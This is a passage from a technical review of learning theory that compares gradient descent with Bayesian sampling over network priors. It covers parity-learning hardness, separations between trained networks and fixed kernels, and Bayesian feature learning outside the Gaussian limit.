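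*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) places itself close to studies like these, which treat simplicity as something that develops during training instead of a fixed property of the architecture. If that is right, counting weight settings could miss part of the bias. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the path of training. They treat learning as compression, which minimizes the length of a description of the function plus the length of a description of the data given the function. With little data, a simple shortcut gives the shortest total. A more complex function gives a shorter one once it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the function. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, networks moved through the same sequence of features as an optimal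 compressor.

This account is close to the Bayesian one, because −log₂ P(f) is the length in bits of an efficient code for f. It predicts how the chosen function changes with the amount of data, so it is compatible with the results on training time. But it does not easily explain h₁ and h₂. SGD takes far longer to learn the parity, even though the parity has the shorter description, at least when measured by counting the possible functions of each type.

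### The prior mass of a staircase

When SGD learns a function quickly, it differs from Bayesian sampling only if sampling would rarely return that function. No one appears to have directly estimated the prior probability of a staircase function in a finite network.

The prior can be calculated exactly at infinite width. In the NNGP limit of a fully connected network with ±1 inputs, the coefficients of the monomials are independent Gaussians, and monomials of the same length have the same variance. If the output has variance one and d = 100, the variances of the 3.9 million four-variable coefficients sum to at most one, so each coefficient has a standard deviation of at most 0.0005. Both h₁ and h₂ need one of these coefficients to equal 1, which is about 2,000 standard deviations from zero. The staircase also needs large coefficients on three shorter terms, so its prior density is lower than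 the parity's by a factor of at least e^83,000. The infinite-width prior therefore favours the parity, which is harder for SGD to learn.

This need not hold for finite networks, where the coefficients are not independent. A handful of neurons that respond to the same four inputs can produce a large four-variable term. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound on prior mass for networks with binary outputs whose weights take one of Q values with equal probability. The bound depends on how many weights must have particular values for a large network to copy a small one. Four ReLU neurons can compute the parity h₂ with integer weights between −8 and 7, so Q = 16 is enough. For a random network with 100 inputs and 300 hidden neurons to copy them, 705 weights and biases must have the right values, so the parity's prior mass is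 at least 16⁻⁷⁰⁵, or about 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

Sampling can still succeed with a prior mass that small, because the number of examples that guess and check needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/P(f). Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem guarantees an error below 10% with 95% probability from about 20,000 examples, although guess and check could take an astronomical number of draws to fit them. The true prior mass could be far larger than the bound, since other weight settings also compute the parity.

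The theorem doesn't cover the staircase, because its outputs are 0, ±2 and ±4. But 15 ReLU neurons and an output bias can compute it exactly, so a similar argument might well apply. If so, a finite Bayesian network could learn both functions from a moderate number of examples. A sampler doesn't have to find z₁ before z₂, so any advantage it had on the staircase over the parity would have to come from the prior or from the staircase's labels, which carry about two bits each instead of one.

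## Proofs that gradient descent misses functions that sampling would find

A parity has no easy term for gradient descent to learn first and then build on. But if the prior gives parities enough probability, a Bayesian sampler can return the right one from data on which gradient descent learns almost nothing.

### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

The parity χ_S is the product of the inputs in a set S, where each input is 1 or −1. The product χ_S χ_T is the parity of the inputs that belong to exactly one of the two sets, because any input in both sets is squared and becomes 1. If the inputs are uniformly random, this product averages zero unless S = T. So if the labels are the parity of four inputs, a guess that includes three of them agrees with the labels half the time, and so does a guess that includes none.

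Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turn this into a bound on the gradient. Let h be a random member of a set H of mutually uncorrelated functions with mean square at most 1. Let F_h(w) be half the average squared error of a network with weights w on the target h. Then

Var_h[∇F_h(w)] ≤ G(w)² / |H|

where G(w)² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output.

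In the proof, p(x) is the network's output and g(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The gradient of the loss is the average of p(x)g(x) minus the average of h(x)g(x), and only the second average depends on the target h. For a single weight j, the average of h(x)gⱼ(x) is the component of gⱼ along h. The functions in H are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and the squares of these components over all of H add up to at most the average of gⱼ(x)². Dividing by |H| gives the average over targets, and summing over the weights gives the bound.

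There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities on 100 inputs, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically below 10⁻¹⁵ × G. 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so it would lose a difference that small. The bound holds for every differentiable architecture, so a bigger network does not help unless its gradients are enormous. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' experiments, a ReLU network with ten hidden neurons per input made no visible progress on random parities with about 30 inputs or more.

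For parities of exactly four variables, |H| is only 3,921,225, and the bound on the typical target-dependent part is G/1980. This signal is weak, but gradient descent can use it to learn such parities eventually.

### Statistical queries

The same idea gives limits for a broader class of algorithms, called statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm has no access to individual examples, but can choose a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receive its average over the data to within some tolerance τ. The gradient of the expected loss is a collection of such averages. Michael Kearns introduced this framework and proved that no such algorithm can efficiently learn all parities.

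Since the label y is 1 or −1, any query splits into a part that doesn't depend on y and a part yψ(x). The average of the second part is the component of ψ along the target parity. The squares of ψ's components along all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a component larger than τ. For the others, an answer of zero for this part is within the tolerance. With τ = 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 parities, so it takes at least 39,000 queries to single out one of the 3.9 million.

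But this doesn't fully explain why gradient descent fails, for two reasons that Shoshani and Shamir (2025) give in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. The bound allows the errors in the answers to be adversarial, whereas gradient descent gets exact averages or unbiased estimates of them. The bound also shows only that each algorithm has some parity it can't learn, and that parity may depend on the algorithm, so it doesn't explain why networks also struggle in practice to learn one fixed parity, such as the product of all the inputs.

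Shoshani and Shamir analyze a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to compute the parity of a fixed set S of input bits. The weights start out Gaussian, and each training step adds Gaussian noise. The loss is minus the average product of the output and the label, which is 0 for a network that outputs zero and −1 for one that computes the parity. A network with |S| + 1 hidden neurons can compute the parity exactly. But they prove that for every large enough S, with high probability, training leaves the loss within e^(−|S|/18) of zero unless the number of steps, the width or some other setting is exponentially large in |S|.

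Gradient descent misses large parities because a neuron with random Gaussian weights has almost no correlation with them. The average of χ_S(x) × 1[w · x > 0] has a mean square below 6e^(−|S|/4), so the gradient is much smaller than the added noise and the weights move almost at random. The theorem's constants are large, so it applies only to parities of more than a thousand variables when the starting weights and the noise have variance one and the network has at least |S| + 1 neurons. It also doesn't cover SGD, and the proof for the squared loss covers only a single neuron.

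Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study what the difficulty might mean for the loss surface of tree tensor networks, which combine inputs through a tree of trainable multilinear maps and can compute any parity. In these networks, every local minimum is a global one, provided that no smaller weights compute the same function. For the parity of all n inputs, however, there is a saddle point where the network gives both answers equal weight. Within a small distance r of this saddle, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1), which is r^33 for 64 inputs. The paper does not prove that training passes near the saddle.

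### A sampler that considers only parities

Suppose a sampler has a uniform prior over the 3,921,225 parities of four variables among 100 inputs. A wrong parity matches the label of each random example with probability one half, so it fits all 30 examples with probability 2⁻³⁰. The expected number of wrong parities that fit is about 0.004, so the posterior almost always contains only the correct parity.

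Online gradient descent needs about a million fresh examples. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that a variant called sign-SGD learns a parity of k of the d inputs in only about log d steps. However, each step uses a batch of about d^(k−1) examples, so sign-SGD does not need less data.

The comparison with 30 examples is unfair, though, because the sampler knows in advance that the target is a parity of four variables. A neural network's prior also covers an enormous number of other functions. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), the probability that a randomly initialized network correlates substantially with a given sparse parity is exponentially small in the number of inputs.

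### Samplers with a neural network's prior

Buzaglo and colleagues give a simple argument that guess and check can still generalize when the target f has a tiny prior probability P(f). Guess and check would draw f itself after about 1/P(f) tries, so it effectively chooses from a list of about 1/P(f) functions fixed before it saw the data. A function with error above ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Once n is somewhat larger than log(1/P(f))/ε, the list probably contains no function with error above ε that fits all the examples.

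If a narrow network computes the target, a wide one also computes it when some of its neurons have the narrow network's weights and the outgoing weights of the spare neurons are zero. The weights into the spare neurons can take any value. The guarantee of about 20,000 examples for the four-variable parity comes from this construction.

The guarantee grows slowly with the size of the parity. Six neurons can compute a parity of six variables, which fixes 907 weights and biases in the same network of 300 hidden neurons, and about 25,000 examples are then enough. By the conjectures about the leap, gradient descent would need 10¹⁰ online steps, or a million examples if training reuses them. A typical parity on 100 inputs involves about 50 of them. Fifty neurons and 128 possible values per weight are enough to compute it, and the guarantee is then about 260,000 examples. (For three variables, the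 conjectured 10,000 online steps are fewer than the sampler's guaranteed number of examples, so there the bounds show no advantage for sampling.)

The contrast can also be proved without conjectures. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that full-batch gradient descent can't learn a random parity of k variables in polynomial time if k grows with the number of inputs d. This holds for every network of polynomial size and every initialization, as long as the gradients contain noise that isn't vanishingly small. If k is half of d, a sampler with the prior of a moderately wide network provably needs only d² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to learn this parity.

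This separation depends on uniformly random inputs and on a subset that the network's designer doesn't know. Gradient descent learns some narrow-network functions at once, such as a function that returns one of its inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also cite a similar bound for periodic functions of v · x, where v is an unknown vector and the inputs have a smooth distribution. For these functions, the signal shrinks exponentially with the dimension and the length of v.

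The difficulty of learning a parity depends heavily on the inputs being uniform. If each input is 1 with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, the average product of the label and an input is 0.125 for the variables in a four-variable parity and 0.031 for the rest, so a few thousand examples are enough to identify the right variables.

### Failing to learn and fitting the wrong function

Most of these theorems are about learning from fresh examples or exact averages, but a direct comparison with the posterior requires gradient descent to fit a fixed training set. A run that makes no progress never fits its training data, so it doesn't contribute to P_OPT(f|S).

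A large network could do this by memorizing its training examples. A network with 3,000 hidden neurons has about 306,000 weights and biases. If each weight can take 16 values and the training set has 120,000 examples of the six-variable parity, Buzaglo and colleagues' bound implies that, for nearly every training set, less than 10⁻¹⁴⁴ of the posterior has an error above 10%. A trained network that memorized these examples and guessed on new ones would be in that tiny fraction. Buzaglo and colleagues note more generally that any algorithm that fits the data but generalizes badly must have a significant chance of landing in this small set, and they leave open when practical algorithms do.

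None of the theorems proves that ordinary training would end there. Memorization may also be temporary, since Barak and colleagues found that networks trained on small sets of parity examples can memorize them first and generalize later.

The weights don't match either, because the bound is for weights that take only 16 values. Buzaglo and colleagues have a version for continuous weights in two-layer networks, but it assumes that the data lie some distance from the boundaries where the narrow network's neurons switch on or its output changes sign. For Gaussian data they found distances close to numerical precision, which makes the bound no better than the one for discrete weights. Madhow and Wang's theorem for ReLU networks of any depth covers continuous weights directly and doesn't need this assumption.

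Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, their bound on the error is of order Wq at a suitable depth and sample size, where W is the width of the large network. At a width of 300, this bound is uninformative if even 1% of the labels are wrong, so the evidence that sampling finds parities is much weaker for noisy labels than for clean ones.

### The cost of sampling

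Guess and check needs 1/P(S) draws, where S is again the training set. With the uniform prior over four-variable parities, that is 3.9 million draws once the examples single out one parity. This is no better than the million steps of gradient descent, although most draws fail within the first few examples and take little compute to reject.

Guess and check needs far more draws when it samples from a network's prior. If 100 examples have inputs that are linearly independent modulo 2, and the target is chosen at random from all 2¹⁰⁰ parities, then every pattern of labels is equally likely. P(S), the probability that a draw fits all the labels, therefore averages exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰ whatever the prior is, and guess and check needs at least 10³⁰ draws on average. The guarantee for a typical parity required 260,000 examples, not 100. Madhow and Wang accept that nobody could run the sampler they analyze.

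The advantage of sampling is therefore in which function it selects, not in how quickly the answer can be computed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when the labels are clean, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about which inputs belong to the parity, and Gaussian elimination solves the whole system in polynomial time. A little over 100 random examples are enough for any parity on 100 inputs. This method fails when the labels are noisy, and Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe every algorithm then needs about d^(ck) steps to learn a parity of k out of d inputs, for some constant c. On noisy data, gradient descent may therefore be slow mostly because the problem is hard for every algorithm, rather than because it uses gradients.

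### When gradient descent does learn parities

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 variables among d = 10, 20 or 30 inputs. For every combination, SGD at some learning rate solved the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs, with batches as small as a single example. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k. This is close to the statistical query limit of about d^k, although the exponent got worse on larger problems.

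The networks did not find the answer by luck. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. A random search would also keep getting faster as the networks got wider, but the speedup stopped beyond a certain width.

The gradient of a single ReLU neuron with every weight equal to 1 can reveal which variables a parity depends on. With d = 101 inputs and a parity of k = 4 variables, the average gradient is about 0.0004 in size for each relevant weight and 0.00001 for each of the others. The noise from one example is about 0.7, so averaging three million examples only reduces it to about 0.0004, the size of the signal. Barak and colleagues extend this calculation to a proof that a two-layer network learns sparse parities, but the proof requires starting weights of plus or minus one and batches of about d^k examples.

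The starting weights can matter even more for large parities. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that SGD on a two-layer ReLU network can perfectly learn parities of nearly all the inputs if the starting weights are plus or minus one. With Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent with limited precision fails on the same parities under the loss that Shoshani and Shamir use. Switching the prior between these distributions would also change the posterior, so a fair comparison has to use the same distribution for the starting weights and the prior.

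Extra labels can also remove the difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to take several images of sloping lines and compute the parity of the number that sloped a certain way. When there were enough images in each example, a network trained only on the final answer made no progress in 20,000 steps. With labels for the individual slopes as well, it learned the task within 2,500 steps.

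Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD with one example per step can learn parities of every size, while noisy full-batch gradient descent can't. They carefully design a network and its starting weights so that SGD updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, which for parities can be Gaussian elimination. The construction works for anything that some algorithm can learn in polynomial time, so no proof that SGD fails on such a problem can cover every architecture and initialization. But random initialization would almost never produce the starting weights it needs.

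## Proofs that trained networks outperform infinite-width kernels

The fixed kernels of infinite-width theory are bad at learning functions that depend on only a few directions in the input, but ordinary networks are often good at this. The theorems below quantify the difference, though a finite Bayesian network might have the same advantage over fixed kernels.

### Why a fixed kernel cannot adapt

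A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where x₁, …, xₙ are the training inputs. The labels affect only the n weights aᵢ, so the prediction always lies in an n-dimensional space of functions that the kernel and the inputs determine in advance. The mean of the NNGP posterior has this form, and so does the average result of training at infinite width.

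For a fully connected network with independent Gaussian weights, both the NNGP kernel and the NTK are rotation-symmetric, meaning that rotating both inputs together leaves the kernel value unchanged. Such a kernel must spread its capacity evenly over all directions. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, the target can be split into uncorrelated linear, quadratic and higher-degree parts. There are about d^k/k! independent functions of degree k. For d = 100, the exact numbers are 100 linear functions, 5,049 quadratic, 171,600 cubic and 4,416,225 quartic.

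An n-dimensional space can capture at most n of these functions in total, and the symmetry makes all functions of the same degree equally easy to capture on average. So n examples capture, on average, at most n/N_k of the target's degree-k part, where N_k is the number of independent functions of that degree. With 10,000 examples and d = 100, the limit is 5.8% of the cubic part and 0.23% of the quartic part, even if the target depends on a single input.

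*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) proves a sharper version. If n is below d^(ℓ+1) by a factor of at least a small power of d, every rotation-symmetric kernel method misses essentially everything above degree ℓ. If n is also well above d^ℓ log d, kernel ridge regression with a suitable kernel learns everything up to degree ℓ. This holds even with almost no regularization, when the learned function nearly fits every training label, including the noise.

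The number of neurons limits the network in a similar way when only the second layer is trained and the first keeps its random starting weights. In simulations with 20 to 100 inputs, this model predicted a simple quadratic function no better than a constant did.

### A single neuron

The simplest separation uses a single neuron as the target, σ(w* · x), where w* is an unknown unit vector and the inputs have length √d. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that, under some conditions on σ, gradient descent on a single neuron learns this target from about d log d examples, with error of order (d log d)/n after n examples. Any kernel method with fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) examples keeps an error equal to the part of σ above degree ℓ. For d = 100, d log d is about 460, ignoring constants, while a kernel needs on the order of d⁴ = 10⁸ examples to learn the degree-four part. The exact number of quartic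 functions suggests that a few million might be enough.

That part can be small. In high dimensions, the linear part of a ReLU neuron accounts for 73% of its variance and the quadratic part for another 23%. There is no cubic part, so between roughly d² and d⁴ examples, the error of the best kernel methods stays at about 3.3% of the variance. They need a vast number of examples to eliminate this error, but they might be good enough for many purposes despite it.

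With too few examples, a rotation-symmetric kernel can do no better than a constant on a target with no low-degree part. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of x₁³ − 3x₁, for which the kernel needs at least about d³ examples to beat a constant. But the standard guarantees for gradient descent on one neuron don't cover this function, because they rely on activations that only rise, and this one also falls. A target that is hard for the kernel is therefore not necessarily easy for gradient descent.

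The comparison also changes the architecture, since gradient descent trains one neuron while the kernel represents an infinitely wide network. A Bayesian sampler restricted to one neuron would also do very well. If σ is strictly increasing and the labels have no noise, each example gives one linear equation for w*, so 100 examples determine all 100 weights. The single-neuron theorem therefore shows that adaptable features can outperform fixed ones, but not that training outperforms sampling. It does apply to sampling at infinite width, because the average error of a sample from the NNGP posterior is the error of the posterior mean plus the posterior variance, so the sample does no better on average than the kernel.

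### When kernels barely beat guessing

In the ReLU example the kernel still learns most of the function, as it did in earlier separations. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) asked whether gradient descent can succeed when the kernel learns almost nothing. They measured each method by its edge, which is how much lower its loss is than the loss from always predicting zero. When the labels are plus or minus one and the loss is half the squared error, always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5.

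Malach and colleagues' first example is a parity of k out of n inputs. Most examples are drawn from the uniform distribution, but a fraction α come from a distribution in which each input is 1 with probability 0.75. With k = 7, the average product of the label and an input is α/64 for the seven relevant inputs and α/256 for the others. A linear predictor can use this difference to do slightly better than chance. They built a network that starts out linear but computes the parity of the inputs whose weights exceed a threshold. One large gradient step raises the seven relevant weights above the threshold, and the loss drops to zero.

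A kernel can pick up the same faint correlation but can't use it to choose which inputs to multiply. For any kernel with p features, some choice of the relevant inputs limits the edge to at most

α/2 + p / (2 × number of possible subsets)

With 128 inputs and k = 7 there are about 95 billion subsets, so the second term is negligible even for a kernel with a million features. This bound covers all kernels, including ones that favour particular directions. It therefore has to apply to a family of targets, because for any one target somebody could design a kernel with the answer built in. Malach and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons on this task. It learned the parity when α was above zero, while the kernel's limit stayed close to guessing.

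If the network outputs zero everywhere before training, the NTK must do at least slightly better than predicting zero whenever gradient descent succeeds. Suppose gradient descent works even when each gradient estimate is wrong by up to τ. If the first true gradient were smaller than τ, zero would be an acceptable estimate and the network might never move, so the first gradient must be at least τ. The kernel model has the same gradient at the start, so a small step in that direction improves it too. The guaranteed improvement is τ²/(2C²), where C bounds the size of the network's outputs and gradients. If each gradient is estimated from m examples, the guaranteed improvement is proportional to 1/m, so it can be tiny.

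The guarantee no longer holds when the network starts with a nonzero output. In a second example, most data points have uniformly random inputs, and the label is the parity of an unknown set of those inputs. In the remaining fraction α of data points, the inputs in that set are all 1, the others are all −1, and the label is random. No single input is correlated with the label. But if the network starts by answering −1 everywhere, its average error depends on the average value of each input, which reveals the set. One gradient step then reduces the loss to at most α. Any kernel with a polynomial number of features, chosen without knowledge of the input distribution, has an exponentially small edge for some choices of the set.

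Both constructions depend on a single large gradient step and a network whose weights are mostly fixed by design. Malach and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unnatural, and their ReLU experiment supports only the first example.

### Gradient flow without special stages

Many separations depend on modified training, such as taking one large step on the first layer and then training the second layer separately. Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues (2023) sought a proof without such changes in *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent*. The target function is an even polynomial of degree four in one unknown direction, and the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions. A two-layer network trained by projected gradient flow, which keeps each neuron's weight vector at length one, learns the target from about d^3.1 examples, while any kernel that depends only on the inner product of its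 inputs needs nearly d^4. The result also holds for projected gradient descent with small enough steps.

The quadratic part of the target helps this network learn the quartic part, as the first terms of a staircase help SGD learn the later ones. At the start of training, a neuron's alignment with the hidden direction is only about 1/√d. The quadratic part makes nearly all the alignments grow by the same factor, much as in power iteration, and the network can then use the direction it has found to fit the quartic part. A kernel can learn the quadratic part from about d² examples, but this doesn't help it learn the quartic part.

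The size of this advantage at realistic dimensions is unclear. At d = 100, the kernel bound of d⁴/(ln d)⁶ is only about 10,500 examples, while the network's bound of d^3.1 is 1.6 million. Ignoring constants, the two bounds don't cross until d is about 460 million. The logarithms are probably an artefact of the proof. By the counting argument above, a kernel's average error at d = 100 stays above three quarters of the quartic part until the kernel has 1.1 million examples, which would move the crossing to around d = 160. The network's error bound also falls very slowly, in proportion to 1/(log log d)².

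The network is also somewhat unusual, with equal, fixed output weights, a polynomial activation, and a width of at least about d^4.05. The proof requires the target to have a quadratic part.

### A separation for every input distribution

All the training guarantees so far assume something about the inputs. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether this is unavoidable. A linear model with fixed features may be able to learn anything that gradient descent can learn under every input distribution.

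The relevant measure is dimension complexity, the smallest number of features such that every function in a class of yes-or-no functions is exactly the sign of some weighted sum of them. This measure is also relevant to learning, where some error is acceptable. By a standard minimax argument, for any smaller set of features there is a function in the class and an input distribution on which no weighted sum has a lower squared error than always answering zero.

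In *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, Patel (2026) found a class of functions that statistical query algorithms can learn more efficiently than its dimension complexity suggests. In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, Barzilai (2026) then proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class with a gradient-based method. Each function has m³ binary inputs, divided into m blocks of m². Each block has a condition that requires some of its inputs to have particular values, and the function outputs true if at least one block meets its condition.

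Each hidden neuron receives one block, together with the negation of every input in it. Barzilai calls these 2m² values literals, and exactly m² of them equal 1 on any example. Training starts with a single step on the hidden layer. While computing the gradient, the algorithm adds separate random noise to each neuron's bias for each example. By chance, this leaves some neurons active only on a small set of examples, all with the answer yes. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so if such a neuron has a positive output weight, its weight rises by exactly 1 on every literal that equals 1 in at least one of those examples. Its other literal weights stay the same.

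Suppose m = 2, so each block has four inputs, and the condition is that the first input is 1 and the third is 0. Suppose also that a neuron is active only on two examples, whose values in this block are 1001 and 1100. Together, these examples contain every literal except "the first input is 0" and "the third input is 1". The step therefore raises six weights and leaves the weights for those two literals unchanged. Four literals equal 1 on any input, so the six raised weights contribute 4 minus the number of true literals among the other two. Those two literals are the ways to violate the condition, so this contribution falls by 1 for each violation.

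In larger blocks, a small set of examples leaves some irrelevant literals in the count, and the proof allows for up to r of them. It combines many counters, with different biases and slightly different starting weights, into a function that is 1 when an input meets the condition and close to 0 when the input violates it in one to r ways. Finding suitable counters by chance requires a width of about e^(m²/r), which falls as r grows. But a larger r also requires a polynomial of higher degree, which introduces a factor of about e^√r. The two balance when r is about m^(4/3), where both exponents are m^(2/3), up to logarithms.

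The second stage freezes the hidden layer and trains the output weights with projected SGD on the logistic loss. This problem is convex, so SGD finds a good combination of counters if one exists. For any input distribution and an expected error of at most ε,

training time ≤ exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)))

dimension complexity ≥ 2^(cm)

for some constant c > 0. For any large enough time budget R, there is therefore a class that the network learns within time R but for which fixed features need a dimension of at least R^Ω((log R)^(1/3)). This eventually exceeds every fixed power of R. "Eventually" may be a long way off, since m overtakes m^(2/3) log² m for good only when m is about 24 million, even if ε and all the constants are ignored.

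Barzilai describes the algorithm as natural, and it is much closer to ordinary training than Patel's specialized learner. But it still relies on injected noise, two separate stages and a network whose connections match the blocks. Whether SGD can achieve a similar separation without injected noise is an open question.

Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, prove that if mini-batch SGD can learn a target without assumptions about the input distribution, then a polynomial number of random features can approximate the target with high probability. Barzilai's theorem, which seems to conflict with this result, doesn't rule out good approximations from random features, such as those of a finite network at initialization. This is because dimension complexity requires one fixed set of features to work for every function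 in the class, while a random set may approximate most targets well and fail on a few.

### How the separations compare

| Result | Fixed features covered | Training method | Advantage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Rotation-symmetric kernels, including the NNGP and NTK of fully connected networks | Ordinary gradient descent on one neuron | Samples: about d log d, against d^(ℓ+1) to get beyond degree ℓ |
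| Malach and colleagues, biased inputs | Any kernel with polynomially many features | One large step in a specially built network | Error: zero, against almost 0.5 |
| Malach and colleagues, revealed subset | The same, if chosen without knowledge of the inputs | The same, from a nonzero output | Error: at most α, against 0.5 minus an exponentially small amount |
| Mahankali and colleagues | Inner-product kernels, including the NNGP and NTK | Projected gradient flow with a fixed output layer | Samples: about d^3.1, against nearly d⁴ |
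| Barzilai | Any fixed feature map | One noisy sign step, then SGD on the output layer | Training time, against number of features |

The results with the broadest lower bounds use the least ordinary training methods, and no result in the table covers ordinary training of every layer in a deep network. Barzilai's bound limits what a kernel can do with a manageable number of features, so it has little direct bearing on the infinite-width NTK, which can have as many features as there are possible inputs.

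### Where kernels do as well or better

No method can beat a kernel on every kind of target. If the target is a random draw from the NNGP, the mean of the NNGP posterior has the lowest possible average squared error, so a trained network can at best match it. Such targets depend on all directions equally, so a network has no hidden direction to discover. Malach and colleagues also cite experiments in which the NTK sometimes outperformed gradient descent on the actual network.

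Kernel methods can also learn features if the kernel can change. The Recursive Feature Machine learns from the labels which input directions matter and adjusts its kernel accordingly. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera et al., 2026) compared it with two-layer networks on data from several clusters, where the target depended on a different direction in each cluster. With one or two clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine performed about as well as the networks and much better than a fixed kernel. As the number of clusters grew, its lead over the fixed kernel shrank, while the networks stayed ahead of both.

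The networks did this because many of their neurons specialized in a single cluster, although the training data had no cluster labels. With enough data, the networks outperformed a set of fixed kernels that were given the true clusters and fitted separately to each one. Another set, which also learned features within each cluster, outperformed the networks.

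## Calculations of what Bayesian networks learn outside the Gaussian limit

When a trained network outperforms the NNGP, the posterior of the same finite network might outperform it by as much, because the features of networks sampled from that posterior can also adapt to the data. Several groups, many of them physicists, have calculated what such posteriors learn.

### Why the scale of the output matters

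Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and random weights:

f(x) = N^(−γ) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) uses the exponent γ to move between two scalings of a network of width N. With γ = 1/2, the standard scaling, a random network has outputs of order one. It can fit a fixed number of examples if each neuron shifts by about 1/√N, so at infinite width the features stay at their random values. With γ = 1, the mean-field scaling, a random network's outputs are only about 1/√N, so fitting labels of order one requires a typical neuron to change substantially at any width.

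Features can also change under the standard scaling if the number of examples grows in proportion to the width, because many small shifts add up.

### A two-layer linear network

The calculation is short when φ is linear. Let every weight have a standard normal prior, let the P training inputs be orthonormal, and let y be the vector of their targets. Write q for the average of aᵢ² over the neurons. For fixed output weights, the network's values on the training inputs are independent Gaussians with variance N^(1−2γ)q. Multiplying their density at y by the prior density of q gives the exact noiseless posterior

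p(q|S) ∝ q^((N−P)/2 − 1) exp(−Nq/2 − N^(2γ−1)|y|²/(2q))

The features are the hidden neurons' activations. Averaging the product of two examples' activations over the neurons gives a feature kernel K. Fitting the data fixes one component of each example's activations, the one along the output weights, and leaves the rest random. For fixed P and large N,

K = I + N^(2γ−2) yyᵀ/q

The identity matrix I is the kernel before any data. The second term increases the kernel's similarity between examples with similar targets. Under the standard scaling, q tends to 1 and this term shrinks as 1/N, so its size is 0.001 with a thousand neurons and |y| = 1. Under the mean-field scaling, q tends to the positive solution of q² − q − |y|² = 0, which is 1.62 for |y| = 1, and the term's size stays at 0.62 at any width.

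Under the standard scaling, with P = αN examples for N neurons and an average squared target of v, q solves q² − (1−α)q − αv = 0. When there are as many examples as neurons (α = 1) and v = 4, q is 2, and the kernel's strength along the targets rises from 1 to 3.

None of this changes the average prediction. Any new input is the sum of a part within the span of the training inputs and a part orthogonal to them. Every posterior sample matches the minimum-norm solution on the first part and gives a random output with mean zero on the second. Learning features changes only the variance of that random output, which is N^(1−2γ)q for a unit input.

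Gradient flow starting from a draw of the same prior learns slightly different features from those of the posterior. Under the mean-field scaling, let u be the vector of hidden activations along the direction of the targets, and a the vector of output weights. During training, a + u grows and a − u shrinks by the same factor until the network fits the targets. The mean square of each vector ends at √(1 + |y|²), which is 1.41 for |y| = 1, compared with 1.62 under the posterior. At infinite width, both procedures still return the minimum-norm function, so a difference in features doesn't show that two networks compute different functions.

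### More layers

Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the noiseless posterior exactly for linear networks with one output and any depth, widths and dataset. As with two layers, the average prediction is always the minimum-norm one, and the data affect only the spread of predictions in unseen directions.

Depth makes this spread depend more on the data. Suppose that the mean square of the targets is four times what the prior predicts, and that there are as many examples as neurons per layer. By Hanin and Zlokapa's formula, the posterior variance in an unseen direction is 2 times the prior variance with one hidden layer, 2.8 times with three and 3.5 times with nine. As depth increases, the ratio approaches 4, the value under which the training data are most probable. When the width N is much larger than both the depth L and the number of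 examples P, these three quantities affect the posterior through the combination LP/N, which they call the effective depth.

These calculations don't compare the posterior with gradient training. For these networks, gradient descent from a very small initialization would produce outputs close to zero in every direction absent from the training data. This matches the posterior mean, but a typical posterior sample is far from that mean.

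### Kernels that adapt to the data

Calculations for nonlinear networks need approximations or a limit. *Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches, one in which the data change only the overall scale of the NNGP kernel and one in which the whole kernel adapts. It credits the second to Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, who developed it for some convolutional networks in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (2021). In an adaptive-kernel theory, the errors on the training examples change the distribution of hidden activations, which changes the kernel, which changes the errors. The solution is a kernel that this loop leaves unchanged.

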